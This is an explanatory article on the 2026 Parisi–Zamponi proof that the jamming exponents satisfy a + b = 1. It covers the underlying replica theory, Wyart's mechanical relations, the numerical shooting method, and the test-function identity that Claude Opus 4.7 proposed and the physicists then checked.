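# How Claude supplied the key idea in Parisi and Zamponi's 2026 proof about jamming

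## The unproved equation a + b = 1 in the theory of jamming

In June 2026 the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, of Sapienza University in Rome, posted a proof that two numbers in the theory of jamming, a and b, add up to exactly 1. They and three colleagues had noticed the relation in numerical calculations more than a decade earlier but had been unable to prove it. In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) write that they obtained the proof in conversations with two language models made by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then verified it themselves.

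### Jamming and its exponents

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid without forming a crystal. In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi illustrates it with a box of tennis balls that float without weight or friction. A few balls fly about like the molecules of a gas. With more balls, or bigger ones, each soon runs into its neighbours, and at a critical density the neighbours hold every ball in place. The balls may end up in a regular pattern, but if someone squeezes them quickly, they have no time to form one and become stuck in a disordered arrangement.

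In three dimensions the locked balls typically fill about 64% of the space, against 74% for the densest crystal, according to Kallus (2015), in *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition*. The exact density varies with the way the packing came about. The average number of contacts does not. In a space of d dimensions each ball touches 2d others on average, which makes six in ordinary space, and this is the smallest number that can keep the packing still. Each ball has d directions in which it could move, each contact blocks one motion, and two balls share every contact. Physicists call such a packing isostatic. If a single contact opens, balls throughout the packing can start to move. (A few loose balls, the "rattlers", sit in cages without bearing any load, and physicists leave them out of the count.)

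Near this point, several quantities follow power laws, meaning that each varies as a fixed power, called the exponent, of another quantity. Three of these exponents matter here.

The exponent α describes balls that almost touch. At jamming, the density of pairs separated by a gap h grows as h^(−α) when h shrinks towards zero. With the theoretical value of α, about 0.41, the density rises by a third each time the gap halves.

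The exponent θ describes balls that touch but press on each other only weakly. The density of contacts with force w falls as w^θ when w goes to zero, so very weak contacts are rare, and a larger θ makes them rarer.

The exponent κ describes vibrations just short of jamming. Hard balls at a high pressure p still rattle a little, and their mean squared displacement shrinks as p^(−κ). If each ball rattled alone in a cage of fixed neighbours, κ would be 2, and ten times the pressure would cut the mean squared displacement a hundredfold. The theory gives κ as about 1.416, so the same increase in pressure cuts it only about 26-fold. Near jamming the balls move collectively, much farther than any one ball could move if its neighbours stayed fixed.

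### Why the theory uses infinitely many dimensions

A dense packing in three dimensions has no small quantity on which to base an approximation. Physicists in several fields usually deal with this by first solving the problem in infinitely many dimensions and then checking which results still hold in three.

In *Exact computation of the critical exponents of the jamming transition*, the slides of a talk in Kyoto, Zamponi (2015) explains geometrically why this helps with hard spheres. The number of balls that fit around a central ball grows exponentially with d, while the number that touch it at jamming is only 2d. With so many possible positions, the neighbours of a ball are almost independent of one another. Three-ball encounters become negligible compared with two-ball encounters, so a theory that contains only pairs is exact in the limit. Physicists call this a mean-field theory.

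Zamponi says it is "very debated" how much of such a theory carries over to real space for the glass transition, where a liquid stops flowing without crystallising. There is better reason to expect it to carry over for jamming, because in simulations the properties of jamming hardly change with the number of dimensions.

Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues worked out the infinite-dimensional theory of jamming in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2014. The theory is called CKPUZ, after the initials of Charbonneau, Kurchan, Parisi, Urbani and Zamponi.

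Their solution has a structure called full replica symmetry breaking, which Parisi had found around 1980 in models of disordered magnets. The calculation uses many copies, or replicas, of the same system and compares how far apart their configurations lie. In the simplest case every pair of copies is equivalent. In a glass the copies fall into groups, close together within a group and far apart between groups. With full replica symmetry breaking each group contains smaller groups, which contain still smaller ones, without end. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014), a shorter account by the same five physicists, compares this to boating. At high water a boat can go anywhere, which corresponds to the liquid. As the water sinks, mountains separate the lakes, and each lake is a different glass. When the water sinks further, each lake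 turns into a wetland with a hierarchy of ponds, and the bottom of a pond corresponds to one jammed network of contacts. In the theory, jamming always happens in this wetland. A calculation that allows only one level of grouping gives the wrong value, κ = 1.

The wetland phase is also marginally stable, meaning it sits exactly at the edge of instability. Physicists test such a solution with a matrix of small fluctuations, and here one eigenvalue of the matrix, the "replicon", is exactly zero. The condition that determines the exponents comes from this zero.

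### Where a, b and c come from

The calculation has two variables, y and h. The levels of the hierarchy are labeled by y, from the largest groups at y = 1 to ever smaller groups as y grows. The rescaled gap between two balls is h, which is negative for pairs that press on each other and positive for pairs that do not touch.

The width of the groups shrinks as y^(−(1+c)) at large y, which defines c. At pressure p, the smallest groups lie at a value of y proportional to p, so κ = 1 + c.

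The distribution of h has three parts at large y. On the negative side it has a peak with a height of order y^c and a width of order y^(−c), and the shape of this peak gives the contact forces. On the positive side it settles into a fixed curve that gives the gaps. A narrow matching region around h = 0 connects these two parts, and so connects the balls that touch to the balls that nearly touch. This region has a width of order y^(−b) and a height of order y^a, and the distribution there takes the form y^a p₁(t), where t is proportional to h·y^b.

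The bridge has to join up at both ends. Far to the right p₁ falls as t^(−α), and y^a (h·y^b)^(−α) can meet a curve that does not depend on y only if a = bα. Far to the left p₁ grows as |t|^θ, and the same reasoning gives c(1 + θ) = a + bθ. Solving these for the measurable exponents yields

α = a/b,  θ = (c − a)/(b − c),  κ = 1 + c.

CKPUZ also derived the relation b = (1 + c)/2, which left a and c to find. The equations contain one term that spreads the distribution out and another that makes it drift, and this relation must hold for the two terms to remain comparable in size as y grows.

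### The two equations and the stability condition

The matching region needs a function J(t), which describes how the hierarchy of groups smooths the sharp boundary between balls that overlap and balls that do not. It solves the non-linear equation

(c/2) J″ = (c·s − b) t J′ + J − s + (c²/4)(J′)²,

with J equal to 1 at the far left and 0 at the far right. Here s(t) is the step function, 1 for t below 0 and 0 for t above 0, and it enters because hard balls cannot overlap at all. Primes denote derivatives with respect to t. The equation contains c, and b through c, but not a. For a chosen c one can solve it on a computer by adjusting the starting values until both ends come out right.

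The function p₁(t) solves a second equation, which is linear in p₁ and uses the J just found:

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − c·s) p₁ + (b − c·s) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″).

A solution that behaves correctly at both ends exists only for certain values of a, called eigenvalues, just as a string of given length and tension sounds only at certain pitches. Because p₁ comes from a probability distribution, it must also be positive. Once c is given, these requirements determine a.

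The sum a + b does not equal 1 for every value of c. CKPUZ first solved a simplified version with J set to zero and obtained a = 0.29110 for c = 0.4 and a = 0.38923 for c = 0.5. Since b = (1 + c)/2, the sum is 0.99110 for c = 0.4 and 1.13923 for c = 0.5. Putting J back lowers a only slightly, so the sum still changes with c and equals 1 at a particular value. The question is why the physical value of c is that one.

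Marginal stability picks out c. The condition involves a new function,

f(t) = s(t) + (c/2) J″(t).

At t = 0 the step s drops by 1, and J″ jumps up by exactly 2/c, so the two jumps cancel and f is smooth. It passes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, like a step with its corner rounded off. Three integrals over all t use f, each with p₁ as a weight:

K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt,

N = ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt,

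D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt.

The contributions to all three come from the region where f changes, since f(1 − f) and f′ are zero where f is constant at 0 or 1. D is larger when the change is steeper.

The replicon eigenvalue is zero at every level y of the hierarchy. CKPUZ wrote this as an equation that holds for all y and differentiated it with respect to y. Close to jamming only the matching region contributes to the result, every power of y cancels, and what remains is

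D = 2N.

For an arbitrary c, with its corresponding J, a and p₁, D and 2N differ. Jamming corresponds to the value of c at which they are equal. This condition does not involve K, which enters only when the equation for p₁ is multiplied by a test function. The 2026 proof depends on this function, which can be chosen freely.

### The numbers, and what a + b = 1 implies

Solving all this numerically, Charbonneau and colleagues found

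a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787, c = 0.41574,

with an error that they put at no more than one unit in the last digit. The measurable exponents follow by arithmetic:

α = 0.29213 / 0.70787 = 0.41269

θ = (0.41574 − 0.29213) / (0.70787 − 0.41574) = 0.12361 / 0.29213 = 0.42313

κ = 1 + 0.41574 = 1.41574

The published value of θ is 0.42311, and the difference comes from rounding in a, b and c.

The first two numbers add up to 1.00000. In the calculation of θ, the denominator b − c comes out as 0.29213, which is also the value of a. These two coincidences are equivalent, because b = (1 + c)/2 implies b − c = 1 − b, so a + b = 1 is the same equation as a = b − c.

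That form makes the consequences easy to see. If a = b − c, then θ = (c − a)/a, and adding 2 gives 2 + θ = (a + c)/a = b/a. But a/b is α, so

α = 1/(2 + θ).

Similarly 3 + θ = (2a + c)/a, and 2a + c equals 1 because a = (1 − c)/2. Hence 2/(3 + θ) = 2a = 1 − c, and

κ = 1 + c = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

Only one of the three measurable exponents is then independent. Conversely, if b = (1 + c)/2 and a is smaller than b, either of the two relations between these exponents implies a + b = 1.

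### Wyart's relations

People who worked on jamming already knew both formulas. Matthieu Wyart, a physicist now at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and his collaborators had derived them from the mechanics of packings, without using replicas or infinite-dimensional space.

In *Stability at Random Close Packing*, Wyart (2012) considers a packing of n hard balls under pressure and opens one contact by a small distance x. Since the packing is isostatic, the other balls can shift so that every other contact stays closed. The force in the opened contact makes the volume grow in proportion to x, while the sideways motion of all the other pairs makes it shrink in proportion to n·x². Beyond a distance of roughly the contact force divided by n, the shrinkage is larger, and the packing can collapse into a denser one unless a new contact closes before the balls have moved that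 far.

The weakest contact poses the greatest danger. If the weak forces obey the exponent θ, the smallest force among about n contacts is of order n^(−1/(1+θ)), and the distance at which collapse begins is of order n^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)). If the gaps obey the exponent α, the smallest gap is of order n^(−1/(1−α)). The packing is stable if the smallest gap closes first, and comparing the two powers gives

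α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

This is an inequality. Wyart's further argument for equality is about how packings form. A packing that violates the bound undergoes avalanches of rearrangement, which stop once it satisfies the bound, so it should end up right at the limit. Wyart offered this as a plausible picture that fitted the incomplete measurements of the time. The derivation also assumes that opening a weak contact moves balls all over the packing, as opening a typical one does.

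Two years later, DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014) derived the relation for κ in *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, which treats the balls near jamming as a network of springs. A contact with a weak force acts as a soft spring, and many soft springs make the whole network easier to deform. Earlier work by Wyart's group had ignored the differences between contacts and found κ = 3/2. Including the weak contacts changed the result to κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

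### Why a proof mattered

The numerical evidence for a + b = 1 was already strong. Charbonneau and colleagues wrote that the relation holds "within arbitrary numerical precision", and nobody needed a proof to use it. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* quotes Zamponi as saying the group was still "quite bothered" by the lack of one.

They could not explain why two theories with so little in common gave the same relations. Both theories involve marginal stability, but they apply the term to different objects. In the CKPUZ theory, it is a property of phase space, the space of all possible arrangements of the balls, and it means that the solution describing how these arrangements group together is on the verge of instability. In Wyart's theory, it is a mechanical property of an individual packing, and it means that the packing's network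 of contacts is on the verge of giving way. No one could show that a system on the verge of one kind of instability was also on the verge of the other. The 2014 paper called the two approaches "intimately related" and listed making the connection explicit among the open problems.

The proof connects phase-space and mechanical marginality through the exponents. In infinitely many dimensions, the condition for phase-space marginality, D = 2N, leads to a + b = 1, which gives both of Wyart's relations as equalities. The avalanche argument is no longer needed there, though the CKPUZ theory rests on some unproved steps. Parisi and Zamponi call the two notions equivalent, which is a little stronger than what they derive. They acknowledge in their discussion that it remains open whether one can start from mechanical marginality and recover the structure of groups within groups.

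The proof does not change the values of the exponents. It gives a once c is known, but c still comes from solving D = 2N numerically, and no one has found a closed formula for it.

### The exponents in real packings

Simulations support the predicted values fairly well. The five physicists who developed the 2014 theory simulated 8,000 hard spheres in three, four, six and eight dimensions and found that κ = 1.41574 fit the data better than the older value of 3/2. Several groups had measured α in dimensions from 2 to 13 and obtained roughly 0.4 each time. Measurements of θ were less consistent, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.45.

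Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2015), in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, traced the spread to particles they called bucklers. A buckler has d + 1 contacts in d dimensions, the minimum possible. In three dimensions, three of the contacts lie almost in a plane with the buckler's centre, and the fourth, a weak one, keeps it from popping through. Breaking the weak contact lets the buckler snap back and forth while the rest of the packing hardly moves, so the assumption of far-reaching motion fails. In the theory of mechanical stability, such contacts have a different exponent, 1 − 2α, or about 0.175. When the researchers separated out the forces on particles with d + 1 contacts, those forces followed the 0.175 exponent and the rest followed the predicted 0.423. Bucklers become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows, which explains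 why they do not appear in the infinite-dimensional theory.

Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues later tested the theory more systematically in *Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations* (2020). They found close agreement in every model they tried except packings that were nearly crystals.

Laboratory evidence is scarcer. For *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials* (2022), Wang, Shang and colleagues compressed 4,065 disks of photoelastic plastic, which reveals the forces inside it under polarised light. They measured 0.43 ± 0.03 for α and 0.44 ± 0.02 for θ, both consistent with the theory. The disks had friction, which the theory leaves out, and under repeated shearing α rose to about 0.56, which no longer agreed with the theory. For that α, Wyart's relation predicts a θ of about −0.21, meaning that weak contacts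 become more common as the force goes to zero, and the measured forces closely matched this.

Kallus found a milder case of the same thing in the perceptron, a simple machine learning model that has its own jamming transition and is expected to have the same exponents as spheres. The simulations gave α = 0.404 ± 0.004 and θ = 0.451 ± 0.006. Both differ slightly from the predicted values, and Kallus could not tell whether this was because the systems were too small or because of how the algorithm reached the jammed state. However, θ = 0.451 gives 1/(2 + θ) = 0.408, which agrees with the measured α within the error.

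## How the conversations ran, from numerical check to request for a proof

Parisi had the idea of putting the problem to an AI model. He and his colleagues had made no progress on a + b = 1 for a decade, and according to Live Science he thought that generative AI might offer a fresh perspective. Avico (2026) writes in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* that the two physicists took up the old problem as an ideal test for the new models. Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, quotes a press statement in which Zamponi says they were also "hoping this would reveal some new understanding of the equations."

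### The choice of problem and model

According to Physics World, the problem suited a machine because it was well defined, with a clear conjecture, a known numerical answer and only the proof missing. Someone could also work on it without knowing anything about glasses or packings. Deriving the equations for J and p₁ takes a long calculation with replicas, but once they are written down, proving a + b = 1 involves only two differential equations and one condition on integrals.

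A wrong answer would also be fairly easy to catch. A computer can calculate J and p₁, so anyone who proposes a new identity between integrals of these functions can compute both sides and compare them. Bucci (2026) makes this point more generally in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*. A language model produces plausible continuations of a text, and in most subjects a plausible statement may be false. In mathematics people can make the statement precise and check it line by line, so a model can be useful for exploring even if some of its suggestions are wrong.

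Parisi and Zamponi had good reason to think the relation was true when they asked for a proof. Besides the published numbers, they had found in an unpublished check that a + b = 1 also holds if one replaces the positive p₁ with a solution that changes sign once. Such a solution cannot describe a probability, so it has no direct physical meaning here. The relation holds anyway, which suggests that it comes from the form of the equations and not from a special property of the physical solution.

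Parisi and Zamponi chose Claude because they considered it better at coding and mathematical reasoning than similar models. They needed both skills, since the work began with a computer program. The preprint mentions no trial with another company's model, so it doesn't show whether a competitor would have done as well.

In their preprint, Parisi and Zamponi credit Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's larger models, with deriving the proof "essentially" by itself, "with minimal supervision from us". They afterwards used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and cheaper model, to refine some minor steps.

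### Forty prompts

Parisi and Zamponi deposited the full text of the conversations on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, so others could see what they and Claude each contributed.

According to the preprint, the physicists sent the model 40 prompts. The conversation began with numerical work, and they asked for a proof "only at the end". Live Science describes 40 as the number of prompts it took to get a publishable solution, which could give the impression of 40 attempts at a proof. The count may not include the later refinements, because the preprint gives it right after describing what Opus 4.7 did and before discussing Sonnet 4.6.

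Accounts differ on how much help the model needed. According to a headline in the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, which appears in Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Claude would never have reached the result without days of instruction and guidance. This seems to conflict with "minimal supervision", but the two descriptions may refer to different stages. Bucci, summarising the preprint, says that the physicists guided the model through the numerical study and then obtained the proof. Claude could therefore have needed days of guidance on the equations and the code but very little on the proof.

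### The first task: solving the equations on a computer

Parisi and Zamponi first wanted to check the conjecture numerically at high precision, so they asked Claude to study the equations and write a C++ program. The preprint does not describe how the program worked, but the shooting method is a standard way to solve an equation like the one for J.

A computer solves a differential equation by starting at one point, where it needs the function's value and slope, and moving along in small steps. Nobody knows J's value or slope at any point, only that J must approach 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right. The shooting method therefore guesses the missing starting values, follows the solution outwards and corrects the guess according to where the solution ends up.

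A simpler equation, u″ = u, shows how this works. Suppose u is 1 at t = 0 and must go to zero as t grows. The unknown is the slope at t = 0. With a slope of −0.8, u first falls, then turns upwards and reaches about 14.8 at t = 5. With a slope of −1.1, it goes through zero and reaches about −7.4. The right slope must lie in between, so one tries the midpoint, −0.95. This gives 3.7, still too high, and the next midpoint, −1.025, gives −1.8, too low. Each try halves the interval that contains the right slope, and after 32 tries the interval is narrower than 10⁻¹⁰. The exact slope is −1, which gives u = e^(−t).

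The jamming problem needs several such searches, one inside another. A program can arrange them as follows.

1. Choose a trial value of c and calculate b = (1 + c)/2.

2. Guess J(0) and a slope J′(0), and integrate to the right. If J turns upwards, away from zero, the slope was too high. If it heads downwards below zero, the slope was too low. Adjust the slope until J settles at zero.

3. With the same J(0) and the slope just found, integrate to the left, where J should settle at 1. If it ends up above 1, J(0) was too large, and if it ends up below 1, J(0) was too small. Change J(0) and repeat the search for the slope until both ends come out right.

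4. Put this J into the equation for p₁. Because that equation is linear, any multiple of a solution is also a solution, and one can set p₁(0) to 1. The unknowns are then the slope p₁′(0) and the eigenvalue a. Adjust both until p₁ follows the required power laws on the left and on the right, and make sure that it is positive everywhere. This gives the a that belongs to the chosen c.

5. Calculate f from J, and then the integrals N and D. If D differs from 2N, change c and start again.

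When D equals 2N, the program has found the physical values of all three exponents. It calculates b from c by a formula, obtains a from the equation for p₁, and stops when an integral condition holds. None of these steps uses the relation a + b = 1, so the calculation is a real test of the conjecture.

In step 2, a higher starting slope always produces a higher curve, so the program can always determine which way to correct the slope. If w is the difference between two solutions that start from the same J(0) with different slopes, the equation reduces to (c/2)w″ = w wherever w is positive and w′ is zero, so w is curving upwards there. The difference therefore cannot reach a peak and come back down, and the two curves never meet again.

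### The need for precision

The published exponents had five decimals, too few on their own to distinguish a sum of exactly 1 from a sum of 1.00001. Computing many more digits takes some care, because a computer usually stores only about 16 digits per number.

The equation for p₁ shows why spare digits can matter. Far to the right, where J has died away, the equation has one solution that falls slowly as t^(−α), which is the one wanted. It has another that grows like e^(bt²/c), or roughly e^(1.7t²). Every number in a computer is slightly rounded, and each rounding error mixes in a little of the growing solution. If the program starts at t = 0 and works outwards, an error in the sixteenth digit grows more than 10¹⁶-fold by t = 5 and drowns p₁. In quadruple precision, a format with about 34 digits, the same growth leaves the error too small to notice. (A programmer can also avoid the trouble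 by starting far out and integrating inwards, since the unwanted solution then shrinks.)

### The request for a proof

Once the program had reproduced the 2014 results, the physicists "took the natural next step", Zamponi told Physics World. He recalls the question as "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" Live Science reports that Parisi put it to the model.

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so by then Claude had much more to work with than this one question. It had the equations for J and p₁, the way both functions must behave far to the left and right, the relation to prove, and numerical evidence that the relation was true. It had also written a program that solved the equations, which had required it to work out how they fit together.

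The program almost certainly used the condition D = 2N too, because it had to find c to reproduce the 2014 values, and the equations for J and p₁ do not fix c without that condition.

The proof combines D = 2N with an identity that follows from the equation for p₁, and the physicists had known both the condition and the equation since 2014. Claude therefore had to find a way to get from the equation to the condition, but it did not have to discover new physics or a missing assumption. Nothing in the preprint suggests that the physicists hinted at how to do this, and they write that they had never tried the approach Claude took.

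Claude answered "quite quickly", according to Zamponi. It proposed multiplying the equation for p₁ by a test function built from f, and wrote out a proof in LaTeX. Parisi sent the file to Zamponi, who read it on a plane. The proof contained errors, but Zamponi recalls seeing at once that the central idea was right.

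## The step Claude supplied: an identity from one test function

The test function turns the equation for p₁ into a relation between the integrals K, N and D. Parisi and Zamponi's argument uses differentiation, integration by parts and some algebra, and does not require finding J or p₁ explicitly.

### Integration against a test function

A smaller problem shows the method. Suppose u(t) solves

u″ + t u′ + λu = 0

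for all t, and dies away quickly at both ends. This is possible only for certain values of the number λ, just as p₁ exists only for certain values of a. If u is also positive, one can find λ without solving the equation.

Multiply the equation by a function ξ(t), which one may choose freely, and integrate over all t. By the product rule, ξu′ = (ξu)′ − ξ′u. The integral of (ξu)′ is the value of ξu at the far right minus its value at the far left, and both are zero if ξu vanishes at the ends. This leaves

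∫ ξu′ dt = −∫ ξ′u dt.

The derivative has moved from u to ξ, at the cost of a minus sign. Doing this twice gives ∫ ξu″ dt = ∫ ξ″u dt, with no change of sign. In the term t u′, the function that multiplies u′ is tξ, whose derivative is ξ + tξ′. Altogether,

∫ u [ξ″ − ξ − tξ′ + λξ] dt = 0.

The bracket contains no derivative of u. With the simplest choice, ξ = 1, the equation becomes

(λ − 1) ∫ u dt = 0.

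Since u is positive, its integral is not zero, so λ must be 1. The argument did not need the explicit solution, u = e^(−t²/2), which one can check by substitution.

The condition that u is positive matters because it ensures that the integral of u is not zero. The function t e^(−t²/2) also solves the equation, with λ = 2, but it is odd, so its integral is zero and ξ = 1 gives no information about λ. Taking ξ = t instead gives (λ − 2) ∫ tu dt = 0, and the integral of tu is positive for this solution, so λ must be 2.

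Any linear equation of this kind has a family of these identities, one for each ξ. Parisi and Zamponi say that the general formula follows "trivially" from integration by parts, and that "the crucial idea is to use it to generate a useful identity" through "an appropriate choice" of ξ. Most choices give a true equation between integrals that have no other use. The proof needs a ξ that produces D and N, because the condition for marginal stability relates them.

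### An equation for f

The proof uses the test function ξ = f(1 − f). Integrating by parts twice will produce ξ″, which contains f″, so the first task is to find an equation for f″.

It comes from the equation for J,

(c/2) J″ = (cs − b) t J′ + J − s + (c²/4)(J′)².

By definition f = s + (c/2)J″. Adding s to both sides therefore gives

f = (cs − b) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)².

Away from t = 0 the step function s is constant, equal to 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so one can treat it as a number when differentiating. The first derivative is

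f′ = (cs − b)(J′ + tJ″) + J′ + (c²/2) J′J″.

Differentiating again and multiplying by c/2 gives

(c/2) f″ = (c/2)(cs − b)(2J″ + tJ‴) + (c/2) J″ + (c³/4)[(J″)² + J′J‴].

The higher derivatives of J can now go. From the definition of f, (c/2)J″ = f − s and (c/2)J‴ = f′. The term with (J″)² becomes c(f − s)², and the equation becomes

(c/2) f″ = (2cs − 2b + 1)(f − s) + c(f − s)² + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′.

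The relation b = (1 + c)/2 turns −2b + 1 into −c. The first two terms on the right then have a common factor c(f − s), and their sum is

c(f − s)(2s − 1 + f − s) = c(f − s)(f + s − 1) = c(f² − f) − c(s² − s).

Since s is only ever 0 or 1, and each of these numbers equals its own square, s² − s is zero. (If s were 1/2 somewhere, a term c/4 would be left over. For hard balls s has no intermediate values, because two balls either overlap or do not.) The result is

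(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′.

J now appears only through J′, and the step function only in the last term, where t multiplies it.

One also has to check the point t = 0, where s jumps. If f or f′ jumped there too, integrating by parts across that point would add extra terms. The jumps of −1 in s and 2/c in J″, which cancel in f itself, also cancel in f′, because the formula for f′ changes by

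−cJ′(0) + (c²/2) J′(0) · (2/c) = 0.

In the equation for f″ the step comes with a factor t, which is zero at that point, so f″ does not jump either.

### Moving the derivatives off p₁

In the equation for p₁, the combination p₁′J′ + p₁J″ is the derivative of the product p₁J′. With everything on one side, the equation reads

(c/2) p₁″ − (a − cs) p₁ − (b − cs) t p₁′ + (c²/2)(p₁J′)′ = 0.

Multiply by ξ and integrate over all t. The term with a contains no derivative and stays as it is. In the other terms, integration by parts gives

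∫ ξ p₁″ dt = ∫ p₁ ξ″ dt,

∫ (b − cs) t ξ p₁′ dt = −∫ p₁ (b − cs)(ξ + tξ′) dt,

∫ ξ (p₁J′)′ dt = −∫ p₁ J′ξ′ dt.

The step function in the second line causes no trouble. The product (b − cs)t has a corner at t = 0 but no jump, since t is zero there. Collecting the terms gives

∫ p₁ [ (c/2)ξ″ − (a − cs)ξ + (b − cs)(ξ + tξ′) − (c²/2) J′ξ′ ] dt = 0.

This holds for every smooth ξ that vanishes fast enough at both ends. The speed matters because the integral of p₁ diverges at both ends. Far to the right, p₁ falls only as t^(−α), with α about 0.41, and far to the left it grows as |t|^θ, with θ about 0.42.

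Ignoring this leads to a false result. Setting ξ = 1, which worked for u, would reduce the bracket to b − a and suggest that a = b, but a is about 0.292 and b is about 0.708. The error comes from the boundary terms in the integration by parts. One of them, (b − cs) t p₁, grows without limit in both directions when ξ = 1.

With ξ = f(1 − f) these terms vanish. J shrinks roughly as e^(−bt²/c) far to the right, and 1 − J shrinks roughly as e^(−(b−c)t²/c) far to the left. For the physical exponents these are e^(−1.70t²) and e^(−0.70t²). f differs from its limiting value by the size of (c/2)J″, which shrinks in the same way apart from a power of t. At t = 5 the exponential factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, while t^(−α) is about 0.5. At t = −5 the exponential factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while |t|^θ is about 2. The integral of p₁f(1 − f), which is K, is therefore finite, and the integrals N and D are finite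 for the same reason.

Here the proof also uses the fact that a is an eigenvalue. For any other a, p₁ could not have the right power law at both ends. It would contain a part that grows about as fast as f(1 − f) shrinks, so the integrals might not be finite.

### The two cancellations

The function f(1 − f) is a single hump if f stays between 0 and 1 as it passes from one to the other. It is close to zero at the far left and far right, and it reaches its greatest height, 1/4, where f is 1/2. Its derivatives are

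ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′,

ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)².

The equation for f now replaces (c/2)f″ inside (c/2)ξ″:

(c/2) ξ″ = (1 − 2f)[−c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′] − c(f′)².

Each term in the bracket of the integrated equation then contributes as follows.

| Term in the bracket | Value for ξ = f(1 − f) |
|---|---|
| (c/2)ξ″ | −c f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f′)² + (c²/2)(1 − 2f) J′f′ − (b − cs)(1 − 2f) t f′ |
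| −(a − cs)ξ | −(a − cs) f(1 − f) |
| (b − cs)ξ | (b − cs) f(1 − f) |
| (b − cs) tξ′ | (b − cs)(1 − 2f) t f′ |
| −(c²/2) J′ξ′ | −(c²/2)(1 − 2f) J′f′ |

The term in J′f′ in the first row cancels the last row, and the term in tf′ in the first row cancels the row for (b − cs) tξ′. The proof depends on both cancellations. If either kind of term had survived, the result would have contained another integral, involving J′ or t, that the theory gives no information about.

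The step function drops out too, because the second row contains +cs f(1 − f) and the third contains −cs f(1 − f). (Parisi and Zamponi cite s² = s again at this stage, but the terms cancel without it.) What remains is

∫ p₁ [ (b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f′)² ] dt = 0.

These are the integrals K, N and D, with constants in front:

(b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0.

Since 2b = 1 + c, b − c is the same as 1 − b, and the equation becomes

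c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

### From the identity to a + b = 1

The derivation so far has not used marginal stability. The identity holds for every c between 0 and 1 for which J and p₁ exist, and Parisi and Zamponi stress that it holds for any eigenvalue a. For a typical c, neither side is zero. The identity shows that D − 2N, which measures how far a solution is from marginal stability, is proportional to 1 − a − b, which measures how far its exponents are from the conjectured relation.

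In the 2014 numbers, a + b is just under 1 at c = 0.4 and above 1 at c = 0.5. If K is positive, D must then be slightly larger than 2N at c = 0.4 and smaller than 2N at c = 0.5. Between these two values, a + b − 1 and D − 2N both pass through zero, and they must do so at the same c.

At jamming, marginal stability requires D = 2N. The left side of the identity is then zero, which leaves

(1 − a − b)K = 0.

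If K is not zero, a + b = 1.

K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1, since p₁ is positive everywhere. Numerical solutions show f staying in that range, but proving that it must do so takes a separate argument.

Conversely, if a + b = 1, then D = 2N. One can therefore calculate c without the integrals by adjusting it until the eigenvalue a equals (1 − c)/2.

The identity also explains why the relation still held in the unpublished check, where Parisi and Zamponi replaced the positive p₁ with a solution that changes sign once. That solution has a different eigenvalue for each c, but it obeys the same linear equation and has power-law tails, so the same derivation applies. It remains to show that K is not zero, because the positive and negative parts of K could cancel when p₁ changes sign, as they did for t e^(−t²/2). Parisi and Zamponi think K is probably nonzero in general for such solutions,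 but they do not prove it.

### Which parts were new

Most of the ingredients dated from 2014. Charbonneau and colleagues already had the two equations, the condition D = 2N, and even f, though not under that name. In their version of the condition, f is written out as s + (c/2)J″ inside both integrals.

They had also done similar calculations. To reach the condition, they twice differentiated an integral over the distribution of gaps, each time using the equations for the functions inside it. But they did not go back to the equation for p₁, multiply it by f(1 − f) and integrate.

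Parisi and Zamponi list two things their paper adds to the 2014 theory. One is the identity c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K, with the test function that produces it. The other is the argument that f stays between 0 and 1, which they base on the Fisher–KPP equation, a standard equation for something that spreads and grows.

*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), by a group that included Parisi and Zamponi, already contains an analytical argument for a + b = 1 in the perceptron, where the equations for the exponents are the same as for hard spheres.

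That argument approaches jamming from the other side, where the system is so crowded that it has to violate some constraints, as if the balls were soft and overlapped. On this side the theory has a quantity χ, the rate at which configurations spread apart as the temperature rises from zero, and χ grows without limit towards jamming. The solution has one form at very small distances between configurations and another at larger ones, and the two must join at some small distance δ. Joining them for gaps near zero requires

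χ ∝ δ^(a/κ − 1/2).

For negative gaps, which correspond to overlaps, the pressure gives a further condition. It falls as 1/χ² near jamming, and this requires

χ ∝ δ^((1 − κ)/κ).

Both can be true only if the powers are equal, which means a = 1 − κ/2. Since κ = 1 + c = 2b, this gives a + b = 1.

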